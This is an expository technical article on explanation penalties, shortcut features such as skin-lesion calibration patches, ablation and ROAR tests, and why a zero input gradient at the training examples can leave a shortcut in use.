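# Models that pass explanation penalties while still relying on shortcut features

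## Shortcut features, attributions and explanation penalties

An explanation penalty is a term that researchers add to a neural network's training loss to stop it from basing predictions on parts of the input that people consider irrelevant. The penalty depends on an explanation of each prediction, usually a score for every pixel or word, and grows when the irrelevant parts score highly. Researchers use it because a network trained only to output the right label often learns regularities that hold in its training data but fail elsewhere.

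Shortcut learning is well documented in skin-cancer diagnosis. The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant, and some show a coloured patch, used for colour calibration, on the skin near the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard image network, VGG16, on most of these photographs and then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, positioned to avoid the lesion. The share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same areas with artificial skin produced no comparable drop, so the patches themselves caused the errors. Painting the patches out of benign images had a smaller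 effect. The network still called 78.8% of them benign, down from 99.9%, which suggests that it had also learned a good deal about lesions.

The fault also appears across architectures. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images and tracked the outputs of four architectures. In every architecture, the copy trained on patch-biased data responded at least eight times as strongly as the copy trained without patches.

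The patch is a *shortcut feature*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. The shape and colouring of the lesion are *core features*, which people want the prediction to depend on. *Reliance* is how much a model's predictions change when someone changes a feature's value or its link to the label. An *ablation test* measures reliance by removing, replacing or scrambling the feature and recording how the predictions change.

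A *marked feature* is one that an annotator has labelled irrelevant, usually with a *mask*, an array of the same shape as the input that holds a 1 at each irrelevant position and a 0 everywhere else. A program can make the masks if the nuisance is easy to recognise. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made masks for the skin-lesion images with a program that cut each photograph into regions of similar colour and kept the regions whose average colour differed clearly from skin. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks, found that some left part of the patch uncovered, and widened them. They also note that ruler markings, which the patch masks do not cover, appear more often beside malignant lesions. Marked features and shortcut features therefore overlap but are not the same, and a penalty on the patch does not directly discourage a network from using the ruler.

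### Attributions

An *attribution* is a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to a prediction. A *saliency map* shows these scores over the image or text. The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the derivative of a model output with respect to each input feature, taken at one example. If the derivative for a pixel is large, slightly brightening that pixel would change the output.

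Input gradients are quick to compute, which matters in training because the scores change every time the weights do. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which introduced the penalty discussed below, compared them with LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On small images of digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

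The gradient has a known weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ were set to 0. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal (a black image, for instance) and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

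$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model output, $i$ indexes the input features and $\alpha$ runs from the baseline to the input. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the integrated gradients of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing the integral takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, compared with one for the plain gradient.

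### The loss of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

Most explanation penalties share one template. The total loss is the prediction error plus a constant times an explanation error, and the explanation error compares the model's attributions with targets that the user supplies. For a calibration patch the target is zero. A *gradient penalty* is the version in which the attribution is the input gradient, and later papers refer to it as RRR, R3 or Grad-Reg. In condensed notation, the loss of Ross and colleagues is:

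$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad \text{where } s_n = \sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}$$

The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input features and $k$ over the classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model assigns to that class, $A_{nd}$ is the mask and the $\theta_i$ are the model's weights.

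The first term is the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct class. Ross and colleagues call it "right answers".

The second term, "right reasons", is the explanation penalty. For each example, it sums the log-probabilities of all classes and differentiates the sum with respect to every input feature. The mask sets the derivatives at unmarked positions to zero, and the penalty adds the squares of the rest to the loss. The authors chose log-probabilities because these performed best in their trials. Summing over the classes gave slightly steadier results than using the predicted class alone, though gradients of different classes can cancel in the sum. They rejected the opposite approach, forcing the gradients of relevant features to be large, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an example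 lies far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The third term is weight decay, a standard device that keeps the weights small and the learned function smoother.

Constants such as $\lambda_1$ are usually set by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so this method favors models that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, values ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger value overwhelmed the classification loss, and the model predicted no better than chance.

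Training with this loss means differentiating twice. The program first runs the example through the network and differentiates the summed log-probabilities, $s_n$, with respect to the input, which yields a gradient $g_{nd} = \partial s_n/\partial x_{nd}$ for each feature. This gradient is itself a function of the weights. To learn how to adjust a weight $\theta_i$, the program then differentiates the penalty with respect to that weight:

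$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 \;=\; 2\lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\,\frac{\partial^2 s_n}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial x_{nd}}$$

The mixed second derivative on the right measures how changing the weight would alter the model's sensitivity to the pixel. Each step moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the marked gradients. Rieger and colleagues note that the procedure requires every component of the network to be twice differentiable and more than doubles the memory needed for training. In their comparison, it forced them to reduce the batch size to 16 images.

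Ross and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing attributions to the marked pixels instead of erasing those pixels. Masks drawn by people may be imprecise, so a soft penalty is safer than deletion, and replacing a feature requires deciding what to put in its place, which differs for each kind of data. Their penalty also tolerates missing annotations, because an example with an empty mask contributes nothing to the second term.

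### The decoy-digit experiment

To test the loss, Ross and colleagues added a shortcut to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They placed a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 had a white square (255) and a 9 had a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade was random. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and set $\lambda_1$ to 1000 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

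| Training condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits, no penalty | 98% | 96% |
| Decoy digits, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
| Decoy digits, penalty on the squares | not stated | matches plain digits |

Without the penalty, the decoy raised training accuracy but sharply lowered test accuracy. In one example, the network misclassified a 7 as a 3, and both LIME and the input gradients highlighted the square in the corner. Marking the squares and applying the penalty returned test accuracy to the level the same architecture reached on ordinary digits.

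In a second experiment, on tabular data, the authors joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements from breast-cancer patients, so that either set could predict the label. The unpenalised network's average accuracy dropped from 92% to 81% when they removed the four iris measurements from the test data. A network trained with an explanation penalty on those four measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

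Ross and colleagues concluded that input-gradient penalties can let models learn rules that generalise even when the training data fit more than one rule. The conclusion seems well supported for these datasets, because it rests on accuracy measured with the shortcut changed or missing, not on trusting the gradients. However, the datasets were easy, and the researchers knew exactly where each shortcut was. Rieger and colleagues got worse results with this penalty than without it on the skin-lesion photographs, though memory limits restricted their tuning.

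### Worst-group accuracy

With decoy digits, the experimenter can randomise the shortcut. Natural datasets rarely allow this, so researchers often compare groups of examples instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and shortcut value and report the lowest accuracy in any group, the *worst-group accuracy*. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographed birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%.

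The skin-lesion data show both how this measure helps and where it falls short. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that ordinary training gave 96.5% accuracy on benign images with a patch, 79.6% on malignant images and 55.9% on benign images without a patch. We would expect the last figure from a network that treats the patch as a sign of health. But as Heo and colleagues acknowledge, benign images with a patch may also be easier to classify for other reasons, so the gap between groups doesn't measure reliance alone. A more serious limit is that the archive has no images of malignant lesions beside a patch, the most dangerous group, so no average or minimum over the existing groups can reveal how a model treats them. Nauta and colleagues had to create such images by pasting patches into images of malignant lesions.

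### What a low penalty could mean

The training program computes the penalty at every step, so it is much easier to obtain than any of these measurements, and it is tempting to treat a fall in the penalty as the result. Ross and colleagues came close to doing so in a third experiment, on tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Unpenalised networks always used the corners. When the researchers marked the corners for the penalty, the largest gradients moved to the top row, and they inferred that the network had switched rules. Accuracy could not confirm the switch because both rules gave the right label for every image. The researchers based their inference on gradients, the same kind of quantity that the training had pushed down.

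The method explicitly relies on the premise that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining them should change that behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, distinguish two properties that this premise conflates. *Plausibility* is agreement between an attribution and what people consider relevant, and *faithfulness* is agreement between an attribution and what changes the model's output. A gradient penalty directly rewards plausibility at the training examples and for the marked features. This leaves open whether a low penalty shows that the model has stopped using the marked feature.

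## Relying on a feature and being locally sensitive to it

Someone who says that a network "uses" the calibration patch could mean several things, and a gradient penalty acts directly on only one of them. Let $f(x)$ be a model output for the input $x$, for example the probability of "benign", and let $S$ be the set of pixels that hold the feature. *Local sensitivity* is the input gradient at those pixels:

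$$g_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad j \in S$$

The *effect of a finite change* is the output with the feature replaced, minus the original output:

$$\Delta_S(x, r) = f(x_{S \leftarrow r}) - f(x)$$

Here $x_{S \leftarrow r}$ is the same input with new content $r$ in the region $S$. The gradient at $x$ predicts the effect of tiny changes well, but it may not predict the effect of larger ones, which adds up the gradients along the whole path from the original input to the altered one. A feature can have a zero gradient and a large finite effect, as in the function that flattens out after $x = 1$. It can also have a large gradient and a tiny finite effect. For example, $f(x) = 0.01\tanh(1000x)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, has a slope of 10 at $x = 0$, yet no change in $x$ from there can move the output by more than 0.01.

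*Reliance* concerns a whole dataset. One way to express it is the accuracy that a model loses when the feature stops tracking the label:

$$R_S = \mathrm{Acc}(f, D) - \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_{\text{broken}})$$

$D$ is an ordinary test set, and $D_{\text{broken}}$ is a version in which the feature's values are unrelated to the labels. A patch that raises the probability of "benign" from 0.80 to 0.99 on every benign image has a clear finite effect on those images, but removing it does not lower accuracy because both probabilities lead to the same decision.

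The drop in performance also depends on how the experimenter breaks the link between the feature and the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The networks scored 92.3% on test images with the same imbalance, 79.0% when half of each class had the watermark (a drop of 13.3 points), and 86.3% when no image had it (a drop of 6.0 points). This is probably because removing the watermark from every image pushes them all towards "cat" and leaves much of the ranking intact, whereas a balanced watermark pushes some cats above some dogs.

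Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance by adding the feature instead. If the shortcut goes with class $j$ in training, their score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x^{+}$ is the input with the shortcut added. A score of 0.9 means that adding a hospital tag, say, pulls nine in ten of the eligible images into the tag's class.

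The fourth notion is *encoded information*, which may have no bearing on the predictions at all. A layer's activations $h(x)$ hold information about the value $s$ of a feature if knowing them reduces uncertainty about $s$:

$$I(h; s) = H(s) - H(s \mid h)$$

Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, one for the shape of the lesion and one that equals 1 when a patch is present, and then multiplies the shape by 1 and the patch signal by 0. The patch could be read perfectly from that layer, but its gradient, finite effect and reliance would all be zero. Some repair methods depend on the fact that a network can encode a feature without relying on it. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only a network's last layer, so everything the earlier layers encode about a shortcut remains, but the predictions may come to depend on it much less.

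A correlation in the training data is different from all of these quantities, because a model trained on the data may not have learned it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether models depended on such features, they edited them out of the text and checked how the predictions changed. They confirmed that the language model BERT depended on nine of ten candidate features, and that RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same task, depended on six. They also found correlated features in sentiment classification, but none that the models exploited.

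### How an ablation test works

An ablation test estimates finite effects and averages them over many examples. It starts with choosing the feature and finding it in each input. This can go wrong, as when the automatic masks for the skin-lesion images left part of a patch uncovered. The check is easier in text. Ravuru and Srivastava write every feature as a short program that returns true or false, and run it again after the edit to confirm that the feature is gone.

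The experimenter then chooses what to put in the feature's place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways of defining the output when a feature is absent. If $K$ denotes all positions outside $S$, these are, in slightly adapted notation:

$$v_{\text{fixed}} = f(x_K, r), \qquad v_{\text{swap}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_K, x'_S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\big]$$

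The fixed version replaces the features in $S$ with a constant. The swap version replaces them with values from other inputs $x'$ and averages the results. The conditional version averages over realistic inputs that match $x$ outside $S$. The swap and conditional versions give the same result in general only when the features are independent. A shortcut is by definition statistically dependent on something else in the data, so the two versions can differ for it.

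A constant is the simplest replacement, but it can produce images unlike anything in the training set. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike the first network's training data, not from missing information. A small gray box over a watermark could cause a smaller error of the same kind. A constant can also be a cue itself. In the decoy-digit data, painting the corner square black does not remove the cue, because a nearly black square is the code for a 9.

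With random noise, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a single value and can average over many draws. But noise is a texture, and networks can respond to it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) planted five artefacts in bird photographs, including pixel noise, and their networks learned to classify by all five.

Copying the region from another example keeps its contents realistic, though the combination with the rest of the image may not be. Shortcut research often needs unusual combinations, such as a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which the skin-lesion archive lacks. A more practical problem is that random exchanges seldom add or remove a rare feature. If 5% of images have a watermark, only about one image in ten gains or loses it (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%), so even a large effect nearly vanishes when averaged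 over all images. If the donor image comes from the same class, the exchange also preserves the link between the region's contents and the label.

Inpainting uses a second program to fill the hole with content that fits the surroundings. It approximates the conditional version, and a good program produces natural-looking images. But the surroundings may reveal the shortcut. If part of the lake behind a waterbird is erased, the program will probably paint more lake, and the prediction won't change because the shortcut is still there. The program could also paint over part of the core feature. Ravuru and Srivastava guard against the equivalent problem in text by having one language model rewrite the passage and another check that the meaning is preserved, retrying until both the edit and the meaning pass. If several suspect features occur in the same passage, the default rewrite targets them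 together, so part of the shift they attribute to one feature may be due to another.

After the replacement, the experimenter runs both versions through the unchanged model and records the difference in probability, the share of decisions that flip, or both. Finally, the experimenter applies the same operation to a control region without the feature and subtracts its effect. Artificial skin served as the control in the patch experiment. The control has to match the feature in size and shape, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They erased part of each image in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, trained new networks on the damaged images, and measured accuracy.

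| Share of image erased | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither method accounts for what a model uses. An experimenter who compared blanking out a solid watermark with blanking out the same number of scattered pixels would see a large difference even if the model did not use the watermark to make its predictions.

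### When two cues do the same job

Replacing a feature's value, even flawlessly, can fail to show that the feature matters. Let $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two cues that both equal 1, so the output is 1. Setting $a$ to 0 gives $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so the effect is zero, and the same holds for $b$. Setting both to 0 gives 0, an effect of −1. Someone who tests one cue at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

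The gradient doesn't help here either. It has no unique value at the tie, since a small increase in either cue raises the output but a small decrease in either one alone does nothing. If $b$ drops to 0.9, the gradient is well defined and falls entirely on $a$, but removing $a$ lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9. The *Shapley value*, an attribution from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join the input. In the original case, $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each cue gets one half. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing either cue alone.

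Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection against tests that delete features one after another, because when two inputs to an OR function are active, whichever is deleted first looks useless. The remedy is to remove groups of features as well as single ones, but $n$ candidate cues have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets to test, and the experimenter may not know all the cues.

This matters more when one cue is a shortcut and the other is a core feature. For example, $a$ could be the benign look of a lesion and $b$ the patch. In a benign photograph with a patch, both are high, so $a$ can still support the prediction after the patch is painted out. In a malignant photograph, $a$ is low, so pasting in a patch can determine the prediction. The skin-lesion results seem to show a weaker form of this pattern, since painting out patches reduced accuracy far less than pasting them beside malignant lesions.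 Such a network would seem fairly safe to anyone who ran only the removal test.

This is why the most useful test examples are those in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Adebayo and colleagues create such examples for their score by adding the shortcut only to inputs that the model has not already assigned to the shortcut's class. Ravuru and Srivastava first look for natural examples, taking texts that contain the cue but have a different label, and check whether the model predicts the cue's label more often there than in texts without the cue. Only features that pass this check go on to the more demanding editing step.

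### What retraining after removal measures

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), evaluates attribution methods rather than models. They train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image. In each image, they replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

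They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the procedure began removing the informative ones.

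On three large image datasets, removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the new networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did, at every level from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to the image many times and combine the gradients, did far better than random ranking. Plain gradients also did slightly better than random when they were squared before ranking. This matters for explanation penalties because the penalty of Ross and colleagues also squares its gradients.

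ROAR measures something different from an ablation test, however. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it scores a series of retrained models, so its result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which features one particular model uses. For example, if someone removed the squares from the decoy digits and trained a new network, it should score about as well as one trained on ordinary digits. That would show that the digits suffice for the task, but it would not show that the original unpenalised network relied on the squares.

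Redundancy can also make a correct attribution fail ROAR. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature $x_1$, though $x_2$ would serve equally well. If an attribution correctly identifies $x_1$, ROAR removes it, the new model learns from $x_2$, and accuracy stays the same, so the attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until a whole redundant set is removed, so they measure at several levels of removal. This helps only if the ranking eventually reaches the second feature, and a faithful ranking need not place an unused feature high. Removal can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an additional cue.

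Song and colleagues show that an attribution can get a better ROAR score without describing the model better. For example, suppose each input is two random bits and the label copies the first. An attribution that reports which bit a given model uses will sometimes select the second bit, and the label can still be predicted after that bit is removed. A rule that always selects the first bit, regardless of the model, makes the label unpredictable every time and so gets the better score.

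They tested whether something similar happens with real images by blurring attribution maps before using them. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model behind it, but a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours did so in 74. On ROAD, a later variant with a different way of removing pixels, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, so the counts are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The table above suggests that the scores improved because removing solid blobs takes more information out of a photograph than removing scattered dots, regardless of which pixels the model relied on. This também makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to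 remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

### Attributions tested against a known answer

Researchers often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what an expert would look at, which tests only its plausibility. If the network decides by the patch, a map that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful, and a faithful map would look wrong. Researchers promoted SmoothGrad partly because its maps are less noisy than raw gradients, but Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody had established that a correct map should be smooth.

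Whether the map is faithful depends on which of the four notions it is supposed to track. An input gradient measures local sensitivity exactly, by definition. To find out whether it is also faithful to finite changes or to reliance, researchers need experiments on models whose dependence they already know. The experiments below all used models trained without an explanation penalty.

Zhou and colleagues obtained such models by destroying every other source of information. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original image could predict them. Then they applied one manipulation (a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark) to part of every image with a positive label. A network that scores well on new images of this kind must be using the manipulation. They trained 100 networks, of which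 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy, and calculated the share of attribution inside the manipulated region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features. The share should be close to 1, but none of the five tested methods, which included plain gradients, came near that consistently. The best method was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there. Random scores would place 40% there.

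The measure is strict because it adds up absolute values, so faint scores over a large background can amount to a sizeable share of the total even if the manipulated region stands out to the eye. But this strictness does not easily explain other results from the same experiments. As training went on and the networks relied more on the manipulation, most methods showed little or no increase in its share, and only SHAP applied to watermarks showed a steady rise. Maps also tended to locate a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence for the negative class.

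In the text version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network with an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to the words. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

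Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) looked for the opposite error, attribution on something irrelevant, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Their BlockMNIST images consist of two blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is identical for all classes. In networks with standard training, the gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image highlights places where informative features occur in other images. They proved that leakage occurs in networks with one very wide hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

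A gradient that shows leakage still measures local sensitivity correctly. A network that must recognise a digit in either position has to respond to strokes in both, so a small change in the empty block (the square with the diagonals) may well affect its output. That sensitivity is not evidence that the empty block contributed to the decision. In adversarially trained networks, which are trained on inputs altered slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

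To see whether this carries over to ordinary images, Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR. They kept only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, trained a new network, did the same with the $k$ lowest-ranked, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A negative value means that the pixels with small gradients are more informative. Across four image datasets, they report that gradients of ordinarily trained networks can fail this test badly, though simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers passed. Adversarially trained networks did reasonably well throughout. The test involves retraining, so it shares ROAR's limits. BlockMNIST is more convincing evidence because the researchers knew in advance where the information was.

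The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues is the most recent and has the most pessimistic results. They trained some networks that learned the watermark as a shortcut, others on data where half of each class had the watermark, so that it didn't help to predict the class, and others on data without watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to the same test images and divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. In all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't. Across the three kinds, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or useless in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which uses no information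 about the networks, produced similar maps.

Some of that attribution may be justified. The networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test images had one, so it did disturb their predictions somewhat. This explanation is weaker for the networks trained with useless watermarks, whose performance hardly changed between test sets. Shortcut learning had a statistically clear but very small effect on the ratio. The experiment undermines the common inference that a network has learned a shortcut if the watermark is bright on a map. Clark and colleagues did not include plain input gradients among their five methods, so the result bears on gradient penalties less directly than BlockMNIST does.

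Before a penalty can work, someone has to notice the shortcut and mark it, and people often use saliency maps for this. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps can expose a shortcut. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to dog photographs. They then compared maps from networks that depended on a shortcut, with a reliance score above 0.85, and from normal networks, which scored below 0.1 on all three shortcuts. When the researchers knew the shortcut and made maps for images containing it, the tag and the stripes showed up clearly, but the maps were less effective for the blur. On images without the shortcut, which may be all that an unsuspecting user has, the maps did not reliably distinguish dependent networks from normal ones. Some maps also highlighted the shortcut in normal networks.

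They then studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect the faulty models. With a warning, saliency maps still did not help. The only explanation that did measures a model's dependence on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

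*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, on a scale that applies to every type of explanation method. A detectable difference between two sets of explanations is a weaker requirement than the one Adebayo and colleagues set their participants, who had only one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

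## Why a zero gradient at the training examples can leave the shortcut in use

A model's input gradient for a shortcut can be exactly zero at every training example while the shortcut decides every prediction. A model with a single input is enough to show this. Let the shortcut $s$ be 1 when a calibration patch is present and −1 when it is absent, and let the model compute

$$G(s) = \frac{3s - s^3}{2}$$

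A positive output means "benign". The output is 1 at $s = 1$ and −1 at $s = -1$, so removing the patch reverses the diagnosis. The slope is $G'(s) = \tfrac{3}{2}(1 - s^2)$, which is 0 at both values. A gradient penalty on $s$ is therefore 0 for the whole training set.

| $s$ | Output $G(s)$ | Slope $G'(s)$ | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.986 | 0.285 | no |
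| 0.5 | 0.688 | 1.125 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| −0.5 | −0.688 | 1.125 | no |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | yes |

Ross and colleagues differentiate log-probabilities instead of the raw output, but the derivative is still 0. If the model converts $G(s)$ into class probabilities, the chain rule makes $G'(s)$ a factor in that derivative. The classification loss doesn't correct the problem either, because the patch predicts the label perfectly in this training set and the model gets every example right.

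A network could easily arrive at such a function. The straight line $f(s) = s$ gives the same two outputs with a slope of 1 everywhere. To remove the penalty, training only has to flatten the line at its ends and steepen it in the middle. Two ReLU units can do this:

$$f(s) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac12) - 1$$

This function equals −1 below $s = -\tfrac12$ and 1 above $s = \tfrac12$, and rises steeply in between. Its slope is zero at $s = 1$, where both units are active and their slopes cancel, and at $s = -1$, where both are inactive.

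Integrated gradients catch this failure. With a baseline of 0, the score of the shortcut at $s = 1$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_s(1) = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \tfrac{3}{2}\left(1 - \alpha^2\right) d\alpha = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac13\right) = 1$$

At $s = -1$ the score is −1. A penalty on these scores would stay well above zero until the outputs changed. The penalty works because the path from the baseline to the input crosses the steep part of the curve, as it does in the flattened function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticise plain gradients. The scores depend on the baseline, however. With a baseline of 1, the path at $s = 1$ has no length, so the score there is 0, while the score at $s = -1$ is −2. In a model with many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a zero score for the shortcut doesn't prove that the shortcut has no effect.

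### Slopes at the examples and changes between them

The effect of flipping the shortcut is the sum of all the slopes along the way:

$$G(1) - G(-1) = \int_{-1}^{1} G'(s)\, ds = 2$$

The gradient penalty depends on the slope only at the two training examples. As long as the outputs there are 1 and −1, the average slope between them has to be 1, so training can move the steep part away from the examples but cannot remove it. Ross and colleagues acknowledged the underlying limitation in their original paper, where they called input gradients "first-order explanations", meaning that gradients approximate the model with a straight line near one input.

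How much the output can still change depends on how sharply the function bends. Suppose that two values of the shortcut lie a distance $d$ apart, that the slope is 0 at both, and that the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. At a distance $t$ from the nearer value, the slope can have grown to at most $Mt$. The change in output is therefore at most

$$2\int_0^{d/2} M t \, dt = \frac{M d^2}{4}$$

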